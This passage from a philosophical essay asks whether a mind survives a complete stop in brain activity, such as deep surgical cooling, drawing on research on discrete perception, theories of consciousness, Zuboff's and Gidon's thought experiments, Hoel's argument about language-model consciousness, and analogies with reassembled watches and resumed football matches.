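Forgetting doesn't settle the matter either. The European ground squirrels studied by Millesi and colleagues forgot a maze they had known in the autumn, but that was no reason to think that their minds had been replaced during hibernation. A defender of psychological continuity would say that enough of the squirrels' other psychological features had lasted, and a defender of the capacity view would say that forgetting a maze was irrelevant.

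The stronger the evidence that brain structure alone can preserve long-term memory, the less a patient can infer from her own memories. If long-term memory needed unbroken activity, remembering her childhood after the operation would prove that some brain activity had continued throughout. Since it probably doesn't, she would remember her childhood even if all activity had stopped. A duplicate with the same brain structure would also remember that childhood, without having lived it.

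## Whether consciousness needs unbroken activity while it lasts

Long-term memory can probably outlast a complete stop in brain activity, but experience may depend more on ongoing activity. Even in someone wide awake, it is uncertain how much activity experience needs and whether that activity must be continuous. Some neuroscientists think waking consciousness comes in separate pieces. If there is no experience between the pieces, the gap during an hour of circulatory arrest might differ from the gaps in an ordinary afternoon only in length.

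### Frames and rhythms

A cinema audience sees smooth movement although the projector shows a series of still frames, and ordinary experience might work the same way. White (2018), in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, reviews attempts to measure these frames. In 1944 the psychologist Ansbacher showed people an arc on a spinning wheel and found that the arc looked shorter as the wheel turned faster. He could explain this by supposing that the visual system takes about 12 samples a second. A decade later, Stroud proposed that everything within a "psychological moment" of about a tenth of a second seems simultaneous.

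Other evidence came from rhythms in the brain. When researchers showed people two flashes, the response to the second was strongest when the flashes were about 100 or 200 milliseconds apart, and weakest when they were about 150 or 250 milliseconds apart. Reaction times also rise and fall in cycles in many experiments.

White doesn't think anyone has refuted the idea of frames, but estimates of how long they last vary. Mechanisms in particular parts of the visual system could explain some of the effects, probably including the shrinking arc. A rhythm in the brain's activity need not produce a rhythm in experience, just as the heart pumps in beats but blood moves through the smallest vessels in a nearly steady stream.

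Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, add that no single frame length fits all the results. Two discs that appear within about 40 milliseconds of each other look simultaneous, which suggests frames at least that long. But people can see movement between two stimuli only 3 milliseconds apart, and 40-millisecond frames would usually miss a gap that short.

### Deciding afterwards what happened

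When a red disc flashes on a screen and a green one flashes to its right a moment later, people see a single disc that moves to the right and changes colour halfway. They can't have seen it turn green before the green disc appeared, so the brain must have worked out the movement afterwards.

If the green disc instead follows the red one quickly in the same place, people see one yellow disc. Two pictures of a pair of short vertical bars, one above the other, blend in the same way when the lower bar sits slightly to the left in one picture and slightly to the right in the next. The two pictures together last only 60 milliseconds, but a magnetic pulse to the back of the head up to 400 milliseconds after them can still change which picture dominates what people see.

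Herzog and colleagues explain these results with a two-stage model. In the first stage, which can take up to 400 milliseconds, the brain unconsciously analyses what reaches the eyes, almost continuously and with fine timing. When the analysis settles into a stable result, everything in that result becomes conscious at once, including times as well as colours and shapes. According to this model, if a green line stays on a screen for 50 milliseconds, the viewer's brain labels it "green" and "50 milliseconds", and she experiences both labels together. Her experience of the line doesn't last 50 milliseconds, just as describing a three-day trip doesn't take three days.

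The strongest evidence for separate windows comes from a display of vertical lines that seem to stream outwards from the centre of a screen. If the lower half of the first line is slightly out of place, all the lines in the stream seem to have the same offset, although the others are straight. If a later line is offset in the opposite direction, the two offsets blend and people can't report them separately. *Spatiotemporal feature integration within discrete time windows provides evidence for discrete perception* (2018) adds a third offset. The second offset, 330 milliseconds after the first, blended with the first but not with the third, at 490 milliseconds, although the second and third were much closer together in space and time. This makes sense if the brain sorts events into windows, because the second and third offsets can fall on either side of a boundary. If the brain simply blended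 whatever was recent, those two should have blended best.

*Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci, 2026) reports the newest experiment with this display, which recorded the EEGs of 18 young adults. Starting about 200 milliseconds after an offset appeared, a computer program could identify its position in the stream from the EEG, though the participants couldn't. This information came from activity at the back of the head. Between about 360 and 570 milliseconds after the stream began, depending on the position of the offset, a second pattern took over nearer the top of the head. This pattern differed according to whether people reported the offset correctly.

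Menétrey and colleagues think the change from one pattern to the other marks the shift from unconscious analysis to a finished, conscious percept. They accept that the second pattern might reflect a decision about what to report. They also point out that the timing of a brain pattern doesn't establish the timing of the experience, just as a neuron that represents red isn't itself red.

### The continuous reply

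*In the interest of saving time*, by Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues, argues that the results are compatible with continuous perception. It also argues, partly from brain imaging in awake monkeys, that the networks of neurons involved can't support the sudden updates that discrete perception would require. On this account, what a person sees at each moment depends on a smoothly sliding window of recent events.

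Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, reply that as such a window moved past the two discs, it would contain only the first disc, then both, then only the second. People should therefore see a still disc, then a moving one, then another still one, but they see only the moving one.

This is a good objection to a rigid sliding window, but a continuous process could be more flexible. Some live television programmes go out with a few seconds' delay so that an editor can change an earlier shot in the light of a later one. Even if the editor works in batches, the audience never sees a blank screen. Similarly, the disc that changes colour shows that experience comes late, and the stream of lines shows that the brain groups events, but neither shows that experience stops between groups.

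The two sides also disagree about what an experience of movement is. Fekete and colleagues think that if a person's percept changes, her brain state must change with it. Doerig and colleagues agree that different percepts need different brain states, but think one unchanging state can represent a whole movement. On their view, the experience of movement doesn't last as long as it seems to. They place themselves close to the illusionists, philosophers who think people are mistaken about what their experiences are like. Anyone as certain as Duncan that she lasts through a short thought will find it hard to accept that experiences are shorter than they seem.

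### What lies between two percepts

Even if Herzog and colleagues are right that percepts form one at a time, waking experience may have no gaps. They compare perception to a digital watch, which counts a crystal's vibrations continuously but changes its display only once a minute, showing the old time until then. Each percept might likewise last until the next one replaces it, or it might be conscious for only an instant, with no experience until the next. Herzog and colleagues say that experiments can't settle this, because people can report only the labels in a percept, not how long the percept itself lasted.

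Only the second possibility would fill waking life with gaps, in addition to any that occur when the mind goes blank. Anyone who thinks that a gap ends a mind would then have to accept that their own mind ends several times in the few seconds it takes to read a sentence.

Even if waking consciousness has gaps, a surgical gap might differ from a waking one in more than length. Between two percepts, the waking brain is turning what the person has just seen into what she will see next. A brain at 18 °C does little or none of this. Someone who thinks that continuous brain activity holds a mind together can therefore accept waking gaps and still worry about whether a mind survives the operation. A defender of the capacity view has no new reason to worry about either kind of gap.

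### A burst of activity or the power to fire

According to global workspace theory, many specialised systems in the brain process information unconsciously at the same time. Information becomes conscious when it enters a network that links distant brain regions and makes it available for speech, memory and decisions. Supporters call the sudden spread of activity across this network "ignition".

The burst has to be sustained, but not by the same neurons throughout. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* reports that researchers could decode a stimulus's location from brain activity between about 270 and 800 milliseconds after it appeared if the person had consciously seen it. The pattern carrying this information changed about every 160 milliseconds, so about four patterns carried it in turn. When the person hadn't seen the stimulus, a weaker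 trace kept the same pattern and faded slowly. This evidence suggests that lingering activity alone isn't enough for consciousness.

Munoz-Musat and colleagues point out that under global workspace theory, a waking person could be unconscious between one ignition and the next. The theory therefore requires activity throughout each experience but allows gaps between experiences.

Tononi's integrated information theory instead identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole, and measures the amount with a quantity written $\Phi$ (phi). Calculating $\Phi$ requires the probability of going from each possible state of the system to every state, including itself. Five neurons that can each be on or off have $2^5 = 32$ possible states, so the table of probabilities has $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries. The neurons are in only one of these states at any moment, but $\Phi$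 also depends on the others, because they help determine what the neurons can do to one another.

A neuron can therefore contribute to experience without firing. Supporters of the theory distinguish *inactive* neurons, which are silent but able to fire, from *inactivated* ones, which are blocked from firing. Similarly, a quiet smoke alarm is evidence that there is no fire only if its battery works. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) explain in *Does neural computation feel like something?* that, on this theory, a brain could have a high $\Phi$ even if all its neurons were silent, provided their causal powers were intact.

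A flat EEG would then not prove unconsciousness, even if it meant that every neuron was silent. But deep cooling probably does more than silence neurons. Stecker and colleagues found that the cortex tends to stop responding to nerve signals even before the EEG goes flat. If the cells are too cold to respond, they are inactivated, and both theories imply that the patient has no experience, one because nothing ignites and the other because her neurons can no longer affect one another.

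*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment on whether silent neurons affect experience. Rival theorists designed it together to test integrated information theory against theories that tie experience to the activity of neurons that represent or predict the world. The team will use light to inactivate nearly silent neurons in the visual cortex of mice, then see whether the animals judge the positions of things differently. If they do, that would favour integrated information theory.

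The result may not settle the dispute. A mouse can show a change in perception only by moving differently, which requires some of its other neurons to fire differently, and a critic could always say that this change in firing altered the experience. If inactivating the silent neurons changed no other activity, the mouse would behave as before, whatever it experienced.

### Zuboff's scattered brain

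Thought experiments can separate firing from causal power more cleanly. In *The Story of a Brain*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff describes a young man whose body is rotting. His scientist friends keep his brain in a bath and give it pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire as they would if he were, say, looking through a hole in a frozen pond. One night a drunken watchman splits the brain in two.

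The friends first plan to connect the halves with wires, but the signals would arrive slightly late. So they attach a device to each half that delivers the impulses it would have received from the other. The halves no longer influence each other, and the friends soon see no need to run them in the same laboratory or on the same day. A thousand years later, each neuron sits in its own bath with its own attendant. The attendants still fire the neurons in the right order, although they have forgotten why the order should matter.

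A worried colleague named Cassander, and later his successors, object as each normal condition of experience disappears. The parts of the brain are no longer close together, no longer cause one another to fire, and no longer keep their arrangement in space. For a time the two halves don't fire together. Later the attendants replace worn neurons. Each time, the others ask how a neuron could know the difference.

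Then an attendant named Spoilar takes this reasoning to its conclusion. If none of the conditions matters, one neuron of each type, firing once, is enough for every possible experience. Neurons of every type are already firing in the attendants' own heads, so the project is pointless. Also, if experiences are that easy to produce, nobody's experiences are good evidence that brains exist, yet the reasoning started from facts about brains. Zuboff concludes that the reasoning undermines itself unless Cassander was right about at least one condition, but he doesn't say which.

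The attendants' question is weaker than it sounds. A neuron doesn't detect how far away the others are, but it also doesn't detect the overall pattern of firing, which the attendants think is essential. Scattering the letters of a word destroys the word, even though no letter detects its neighbours. Experience could likewise depend on a relation between neurons that no single neuron detects.

### Playing a brain back to itself

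Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, turned Zuboff's story into an imaginary experiment with methods that neuroscientists already use on single cells. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while instruments record every electrical impulse in every neuron of her brain. The experiment then has three steps:

1. Electrodes force each neuron to repeat its recorded activity, overriding any influence from other neurons. The woman presses the button again, because the neurons that control her hand fire as before.
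2. Light blocks the connections between the neurons in her brain. The electrodes keep everything firing exactly as in the first step.
3. Surgeons cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and move it away from the rest of her brain, while the replay continues. They could go on cutting until every neuron was on its own.

At each step, the reader has to decide whether she still experiences green. Her report doesn't help, because the replay produces it. A reader who thinks that neurons cause experience by firing seems to have no reason to answer "no" at any step, and so ends up accepting that a brain in scattered pieces is conscious. But anyone who answers "no" at the first step has to explain why two brains with the same activity differ in experience.

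| Theory | What experience depends on | Where it stops | Premise the theory rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory | Particular neurons firing | Nowhere | None, so scattered neurons can be conscious |
| Global workspace theory | Information spreading widely through the brain | Nowhere, unless spreading requires neurons to affect one another | None, or that a copy of the firing pattern is enough |
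| Electromagnetic field theories | The brain's electrical field | When surgeons move the pieces apart | That distance doesn't matter |
| Integrated information theory | The neurons' power to affect one another | At the first replay | That the same firing gives the same experience |
| John Searle's biological naturalism | The right causal powers of living tissue | Unclear, because Searle doesn't specify the powers | That firing matters whatever its biological basis |

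Gidon and colleagues suspect that theorists who add a requirement for cause and effect may do so only to avoid saying that scattered brains are conscious. They point out that replaying the activity of a heart's muscle cells would still pump blood, and ask why the brain should be different. One possible answer is that pumping needs only the right movements at the right times, while some other activities need one part to affect another. Suppose two people each hear a recording over the telephone, planned so that it fits whatever the other person happens to say. It sounds like a conversation, but neither has told the other anything. If making information available in a global workspace also requires one part to affect another, the theory's supporters have a principled reason to say that the woman stops experiencing green at the first step.

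Nobody can replay a whole brain's activity, but devices that stimulate the visual cortex already let some blind people see flashes and even colours. If neurons must affect one another to produce experience, adding electrodes should improve this vision only until the device controls so much of the cortex that experience weakens. Such a decline would be evidence against the view that neurons' firing is enough for experience.

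### A device that does nothing

In their later paper, Gidon and colleagues challenge computational functionalism, the view that consciousness arises from the right computation, whatever carries it out. They simulated a tiny "brain" of five neurons. Green light made all five fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the response to green and then replayed it with a device that checked each neuron and injected current only if the neuron strayed from the recording.

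When the simulated brain received green light during the replay, its neurons matched the recording without help, so the device never intervened. But with the device switched on, the neurons would have given the "green" response to any colour. A computation includes how a system would respond to other inputs, so the device had changed the computation. If experience depends on the computation, then a device can change or end a person's experience without affecting their brain activity.

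Gidon and colleagues think this paradox counts against functionalism. A functionalist could reply that the device isn't part of the brain, so the brain's own computation hasn't changed. Gidon and colleagues answer that the whole system no longer responds to red light as it did, which is the kind of change functionalists care about. Integrated information theory has the same strange implication, but its supporters already accept that experience depends on what the neurons could do as well as on what they are doing.

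If only actual firing matters, neurons in separate baths can have an experience together. If unused powers matter as well, a silent brain can be conscious, and switching on an idle device can make someone unconscious. A theorist could avoid these uncomfortable results by requiring that neurons actually cause one another's firing. On that view, the woman loses her experience during the ordinary replay but keeps it while the device is idle, and a silent brain has no experience.

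### Hoel's requirement

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that whatever a theory bases consciousness on must be present whenever the theory predicts consciousness. In his account, scientists test a theory by using it to predict from a system's inner workings whether the system is conscious, then comparing the prediction with what they infer from the system's behaviour, such as a report of seeing green.

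A theory of consciousness can fail by being refuted or by being impossible to test. For example, a theory might hold that consciousness requires feedback loops between neurons. A network without loops can often behave just like one with them, so the theory would classify two systems differently even though all the behavioural evidence was the same. Hoel counts that as a refutation. The theory that anything that behaves as if it is conscious is conscious avoids this problem, but only because no evidence could ever count against it.

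Hoel thinks a good theory needs a property that prevents such substitutions. Suppose the property disappears for a moment while the theory still predicts consciousness. Someone could then replace the system with a non-conscious one that behaves in the same way. If the theory predicts that the substitute isn't conscious, its prediction has changed even though the evidence hasn't. If it predicts that the substitute is conscious, its prediction is based on behaviour alone.

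His own candidate for the property is continual learning. A static system always gives the same response to the same input, whereas a person's response changes because she remembers what happened before. He suggests that an experience may have to leave a trace to be an experience at all. A sedated patient who will forget her conversation with the anaesthetist could still meet this condition, since she keeps track of it while it lasts.

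The learning requirement applies only while there is experience. It doesn't imply that a person must go on learning under anaesthesia, or that her mind ends if she stops. It also leaves open how long a break in learning must be to matter. Learning is a change, so it can be present only over some stretch of time. Hoel cites evidence that substantial changes in the brain can occur within seconds, but the windows that Herzog and colleagues propose last less than half a second.

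The argument also assumes that a true theory of consciousness must be testable and informative. Hoel acknowledges that without this assumption, his results would concern which theories scientists can test rather than which systems are conscious. Consciousness could depend on something that disappears for a moment, even if no experiment could confirm this.

Hoel applies the argument to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They produce text in separate steps, and ordinary use doesn't change their networks, so they take in the whole conversation again at each step. Hoel argues that a simpler static network, or even a gigantic table of inputs and outputs, could give the same responses, so no testable and informative theory could count the basic program as conscious. He leaves open whether a program that kept learning could be. Computational functionalists hold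 that the right computation would be enough for consciousness, and the Turing machine, the standard model of computation, also works in separate steps and stores its state on a tape. A functionalist could say that the written conversation serves as the tape. If a technician stopped the program between two steps and continued the next day, it would perform the same computation as without the pause, and on that view any experience it had would also be the same.

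## Whether something interrupted can resume as the same thing

Anyone who says that a paused program resumes the same computation the next day assumes that something can stop and start again without becoming a new thing. Philosophers who disagree about the cooled patient often disagree about that assumption rather than about her brain. Even if they agreed on the position of every molecule in it and on when its activity stopped and restarted, one could still say that a new mind woke and another that the old one resumed. Since no measurement can decide between them, both sides have to argue by analogy with other things that stop and start, such as watches and football matches.

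### Two beginnings

Locke argued in *Of Identity and Diversity* that "one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence". He reasoned that a thing keeps everything else of its kind out of the place where it is. Two things of the same kind therefore can't begin in the same place at the same moment, and one thing can't be in two places at once. If the patient's mind stopped existing while she was cold, the mind that began in the recovery room is a new one by Locke's principle.

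Locke's reasons don't show that one thing can't begin to exist twice. They rule out one thing beginning in two places at the same moment, but a mind that began sixty years ago and began again this afternoon has never been in two places at once. To exclude that, Locke would need the further premise that nothing can stop existing and then exist again. He comes close to it when he writes that an atom stays the same for as long as its existence continues, but this leaves open whether an atom that vanishes and comes back is the same atom.

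Merricks (2001), in *How to Live Forever without Saving your Soul*, gives a weaker reading of Locke's principle that one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence. On this reading, if $a$ and $b$ are the same thing, the first moment at which $a$ exists is also the first moment at which $b$ exists. Something that returns after a gap still has only one first moment, so the principle allows gaps. Merricks adds that Locke may have wanted to allow them. According to the philosopher Harold Noonan, one of Locke's main motives was to allow for life after death even if people have no immaterial souls. Michael Ayers (1998), writing in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complains that Locke never explains how a match between present consciousness and past experience could give a resurrected person continuous existence, but if Merricks is right, Locke didn't need continuous existence.

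The usual definition of persistence doesn't require continuous existence. In David Lewis's version, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Persistence in Time*, something persists if and only if it exists at various times. A woman who exists on Monday and Friday meets this definition even if she didn't exist on Wednesday. The definition therefore allows gaps in existence, but it doesn't show that they are possible.

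### The watch on the bench

When a repairer takes a watch apart, cleans the wheels and puts it back together, the owner assumes it is the same watch. Philosophers disagree about what happened to the watch while it was in pieces.

One answer is that the watch existed all along, in pieces. Futility Closet's *Scattered Objects* (2013) quotes the philosopher Richard Cartwright, who had a pipe on his desk with its stem removed. He said it was still a pipe, because otherwise no pipe could survive a thorough cleaning. If so, the watch has no gap in its existence, and Locke's principle doesn't apply to it.

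It is hard to say which scattered things exist. Cartwright owned a work in two volumes, one in Cambridge and the other in Boston. He asked whether they still made up one thing and, if so, whether the Eiffel Tower and the Old North Church did too. The same difficulty arises in the last of Labukt's tonsillectomy cases, where a surgeon dissolves the brain in acid. All its atoms are still in the tank, but it is hard to believe that a mind is there too.

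Merricks discusses a second answer, on which the watch stops existing when the repairer takes it apart and exists again when he reassembles it. He accepts that this is controversial but thinks it is coherent, unlike a round square. He compares the watch to a traveller whose time machine takes her to next year without her existing at any time in between. Neither example proves that gaps in existence are possible, and Merricks accepts that something about the nature of identity might still rule them out.

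Other philosophers have applied this answer to people. *The Metaphysical Problem of Intermittent Existence and the Possibility of Resurrection* (2003) argues that a human organism could stop existing through cremation or decay and later live again. Unger thinks any theory that lets people stop existing and come back must be wrong, and he uses this against the psychological view. *Let's exist again (like we did last summer)* defends the psychological view by arguing that Unger hasn't shown intermittent existence to be impossible.

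The remaining answer is that the repairer destroyed the watch and built a new one from its parts. This fits a strict reading of Locke's principle and avoids saying that the watch existed as scattered parts. But it implies that the owner has lost her watch, and that people destroy their pipes when they take them apart to clean them. A defender could reply that "the same watch" is loose talk, like Hume's parishioners calling a rebuilt church the same church. Still, these implications seem too implausible to accept for the sake of a principle whose supporting argument doesn't rule out gaps in a thing's existence.

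The choice between the other two answers matters little to the owner, because on both she gets back the watch she handed in. It matters little to the patient either. Defenders of the capacity view say she existed throughout the operation. Someone who thinks she stopped existing while she was cold can still say she came back. Only someone who also believes that nothing can come back into existence has to say that the operation ended her.

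### Why the same parts are not enough

We need to explain why the owner of a reassembled watch gets back her own watch and not merely one just like it. Smythe, in *SpatioTemporal Continuity and Physical Object Identity*, suggests that a reassembled whole is the same because its parts are the same, and that the parts are the same because each has followed an unbroken path through space and time. He uses this to explain why a car is the same car after its parts are repaired in different places, and why London Bridge is the same bridge after an American bought it, dismantled it and had it rebuilt in Arizona. The real bridge is a harder case, because the builders in Arizona attached the old granite to a new concrete frame.

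This explanation conflicts with another common belief, that things can survive the gradual replacement of their parts. In the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, a crew replaces a ship's planks one at a time while a custodian collects the old planks and builds a ship from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution* explains that the original is the repaired ship if ships can survive gradual replacement, and the custodian's ship if they can survive disassembly. Both beliefs seem right, but if both are true, the original ship is in two places at once.

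Merricks points out that if someone gathered the atoms that made up his body when he was five and put them back in their old arrangement, the result might be a body, but it obviously wouldn't be his. So having the same atoms in the same arrangement isn't enough to make something the same body. It isn't necessary either, because a living body sheds atoms all the time.

Christian philosophers have long faced this problem, because many of them believed that God would raise the dead by reassembling their atoms. In *The Possibility of Resurrection by Reassembly*, Mooney imagines God making one St Paul from the atoms he had when he died and another from those he had at age ten. They can't both be Paul. One of Mooney's suggestions is that neither would be, which is the closest-continuer answer. Alternatively, each person might have a basic component that can go to only one of the candidates. That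 component would play much the same role as a soul, and nobody could check where it went.

Shared atoms raise a further problem. If a cannibal eats Paul and then dies, some atoms belonged to both men at death, so God couldn't rebuild both from their final atoms at once. Mooney replies that God could raise one man, gradually replace the shared atoms in his body, and then raise the other. He also considers whether God could put one atom in two places. A surgeon who rebuilds one brain a few minutes after dissolving it needs neither solution, but both show how awkward it is to make a person's survival depend on particular atoms.

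Merricks asks what could explain a person's return. Suppose that two people who are exactly alike come into existence ten thousand years from now, and that one of them is Napoleon. It is hard to see what could make him Napoleon and not the other. Merricks thinks that nothing has to, because there are no informative conditions that make a later person the same as an earlier one. Identity can therefore hold across a gap with no explanation. This removes one reason for thinking that gaps are fatal, but it doesn't explain to the patient why the woman in the recovery room, and not somebody else, should be her.

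Smythe considers a more useful kind of explanation. If an animal vanished, and two years later one appeared in the same spot, having aged exactly as the laws of biology would predict, we might be justified in calling it the same animal. The later animal's condition would depend in the right way on the earlier one's. Smythe doesn't think such a link guarantees identity, since two such animals might appear. He also thinks people could make sense of an occasional gap like this only because most objects have none.

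### A match stopped by rain

So far the comparison has been with things, but many people think a mind is a process. Herre (2013), in *Persistence, Change, and the Integration of Objects and Processes*, distinguishes the two. A cat crossing a street is one cat that changes as it goes, whereas a process such as a run is never all there at a single moment. Its earlier and later parts are also processes.

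A process can stop without being over. If rain halts a football match at half-time with the score at 2–1, and the teams finish it the next afternoon, most people would say that they played one match over two days. If the teams instead start again at 0–0, most people would call it a replay, and a different match. Several things might make the difference:

- The participants can't. The same players may take part in a replay, and a team can replace some of its players during a single match.
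- The score is a better candidate, but keeping it isn't enough. In some competitions two teams play each other twice and the organisers add the scores together, yet these are still two matches.
- A causal link isn't enough if any link will do, because a replay also happens as a result of the first match. In the resumed match, however, the first half also fixes the position from which the second begins, including the score, the time left and which players the referee has sent off.

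Some competitions resume an abandoned match and others have the teams start again, so whether there is one match or two depends partly on what people agree to count as the same match. Parfit thought the same about the club in his example, though that answer won't reassure a patient who fears waking in pain.

Chess players used to adjourn long games overnight. They wrote down the position, and the next day they could set it up on another board with different pieces. They still counted it as the same game, although only a sheet of paper had preserved the position. If a mind is like a game of chess, a good enough record will let it resume in a new brain.

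If a mind is more like a watch, it can exist while nothing is happening in it. Locke thought animals differ from watches in this way. A watch can be in perfect order while stopped because it has to be wound, but an animal moves from within, and he held that its organisation and its living motion begin together. Deep cooling makes a patient more like a watch than Locke thought an animal could be, because her brain keeps its organisation while most of its activity stops, and surgeons restart that activity from outside.

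To conclude that the patient's mind ended, someone who thinks a mind is a process also has to show that it is the kind of process that can't be paused. Strawson argues that it is, because only co-consciousness could unite a subject and nothing is co-conscious across a gap. Solé relies on the interruption itself, which isn't enough, since a rained-off match can resume as the same match.

The contrast between watches and matches may not be deep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts*, perdurantists think that ordinary things such as animals and boats also have parts in time, while endurantists think that a thing is wholly present whenever it exists. For a perdurantist, a patient who didn't exist while she was cold would be like a match with no play overnight. An endurantist has to say that the whole woman stopped existing and then existed again, which is harder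 to accept, though no harder to accept than Merricks's time machine.

### Embers and records

When campers cover a fire at night and revive it from the embers in the morning, we naturally say they have kept the fire going. If the embers have gone cold and the campers light the same wood with a match, they have made a new fire. The embers matter because they carry the old fire's heat through the night.

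Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, gives a stricter version of this idea. The paper mainly concerns whether AI systems could be conscious, and its definitions are meant to identify which physical process, if any, might be the subject of an experience. In slightly simplified form, a causal bridge joins an earlier phase of a system to a later one if:

1. Changing some relevant feature of the earlier phase would change the later phase.
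2. At least one causal path between them runs through the system itself.
3. There is no moment at which all such paths end and the later phase arises solely from things outside the system.

Khadangi says a system can resume as the same thing even if it stops being active and its matter changes. A dormant physical state can carry its organisation across the pause, and a later phase resumes the earlier one if it descends from it through that state. If nothing carries the organisation across the break and the later phase begins from information that survived outside the system, it is a new start, which Khadangi calls a reconstruction. Merely having a backup doesn't affect whether the later phase is a resumption or a reconstruction, because that depends on where the phase actually came from.

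Khadangi tested the distinction on small language models. In each of 12 trials, a program running a model saved its state to a record and shut down, and a new program loaded the record and carried on. The new program's internal states and outputs exactly matched those of an uninterrupted run. Khadangi still counts the resumed run as a reconstruction, because the definition depends on how a run was produced, not on its result. The trials show that runs produced differently can have the same result, but they can't show that the difference matters to a mind. A functionalist would take the exact match as evidence that it doesn't.

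### One brain, three endings

Suppose surgeons scan a woman's brain in complete detail and then cool it until its activity stops. They might then rewarm it. They might instead dissolve it in acid and use the scan to put every atom back where it was, or destroy it and use the scan to build an identical brain from new atoms. In all three cases, the woman who wakes up remembers the ward, and no test of her memory or behaviour could show which procedure the surgeons used.

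| Principle | Rewarmed | Rebuilt from its own atoms | Rebuilt from new atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing can begin twice (Locke, read strictly) | Same mind, if it existed while cold | New mind, unless it existed in the acid | New mind |
| The same parts make the same whole (Smythe) | Same mind | Same mind, if atoms count as the parts | New mind |
| The same physical carrier has to link the phases (Khadangi) | Same mind | New mind | New mind |
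| An accurate record is enough, as in chess | Same mind | Same mind | Same mind, if nobody makes a second one |

The cold brain carries its own organisation, so if a surgeon altered one of its connections, the patient would wake with that connection altered. When the brain is dissolved, the scan carries its organisation. Stirring the acid would make no difference, because the machine returns each atom to its recorded place, but an error in the scan would change the brain it built. The dissolved brain therefore counts as a reconstruction on Khadangi's definition. This isn't completely clear, because the third condition on a bridge excludes only phases that arise solely from outside, and the atoms came from the old brain.

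Smythe's principle implies the opposite about the dissolved brain, and he applies it to a similar case. In *Star Trek*, a machine breaks the crew of the Enterprise into atoms and reassembles them elsewhere, and Smythe treats the crew as the same people because their atoms are the same. But atoms are much less like watch wheels than this suggests. A repairer can often tell where a wheel goes from its shape, so the wheels themselves preserve most of the watch's design. Atoms in a tank of acid are more like molten brass. If the repairer melted the wheels and cast new ones from the same brass, following a drawing, few people would say that he had returned the same watch.

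That helps to explain two judgments that Mooney reports. A watch can plausibly survive some kinds of disassembly, but a person could not plausibly survive being reassembled after total decomposition. Yet there is a continuous range between taking a watch apart into its wheels and melting it down. Surgeons could separate a cold brain into large blocks, thin slices or single cells before rejoining it, and the smaller the pieces, the more of their arrangement would have to come from the scan. Nothing along that range marks the point at which repairing the brain becomes making a new one.

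The distinction between the two rebuilt brains is also hard to defend, because both get their whole arrangement from the same scan, and a living brain replaces its atoms anyway.

Khadangi's line avoids that problem but depends on where a system ends. Suppose an implant has stored some of the patient's memories for years, and the surgeons switch it off along with her brain. It seems reasonable to count the implant as part of the system that preserves her mind during the operation. But then a memory stored on the implant has been preserved in the right way, while the same memory stored on the hospital's computer has not. Khadangi accepts that the result depends partly on the boundaries and level of detail a researcher chooses, but asks that it stay the same across all reasonable choices, which it might not for the implant.

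The definition is also very lenient about repairs, since a bridge needs only one causal path. Suppose vitrification damages some of the connections in a patient's brain and technicians restore them from a scan. If they restored one connection in a hundred, almost everyone would say they had repaired her brain. If they restored all but one, the surviving connection would still link the two phases, and on a literal reading the old mind would have resumed. If that connection had also been lost, a new mind would have woken. Khadangi could require that most of the organisation persist in the tissue through the gap, but would then have to say how much is enough.
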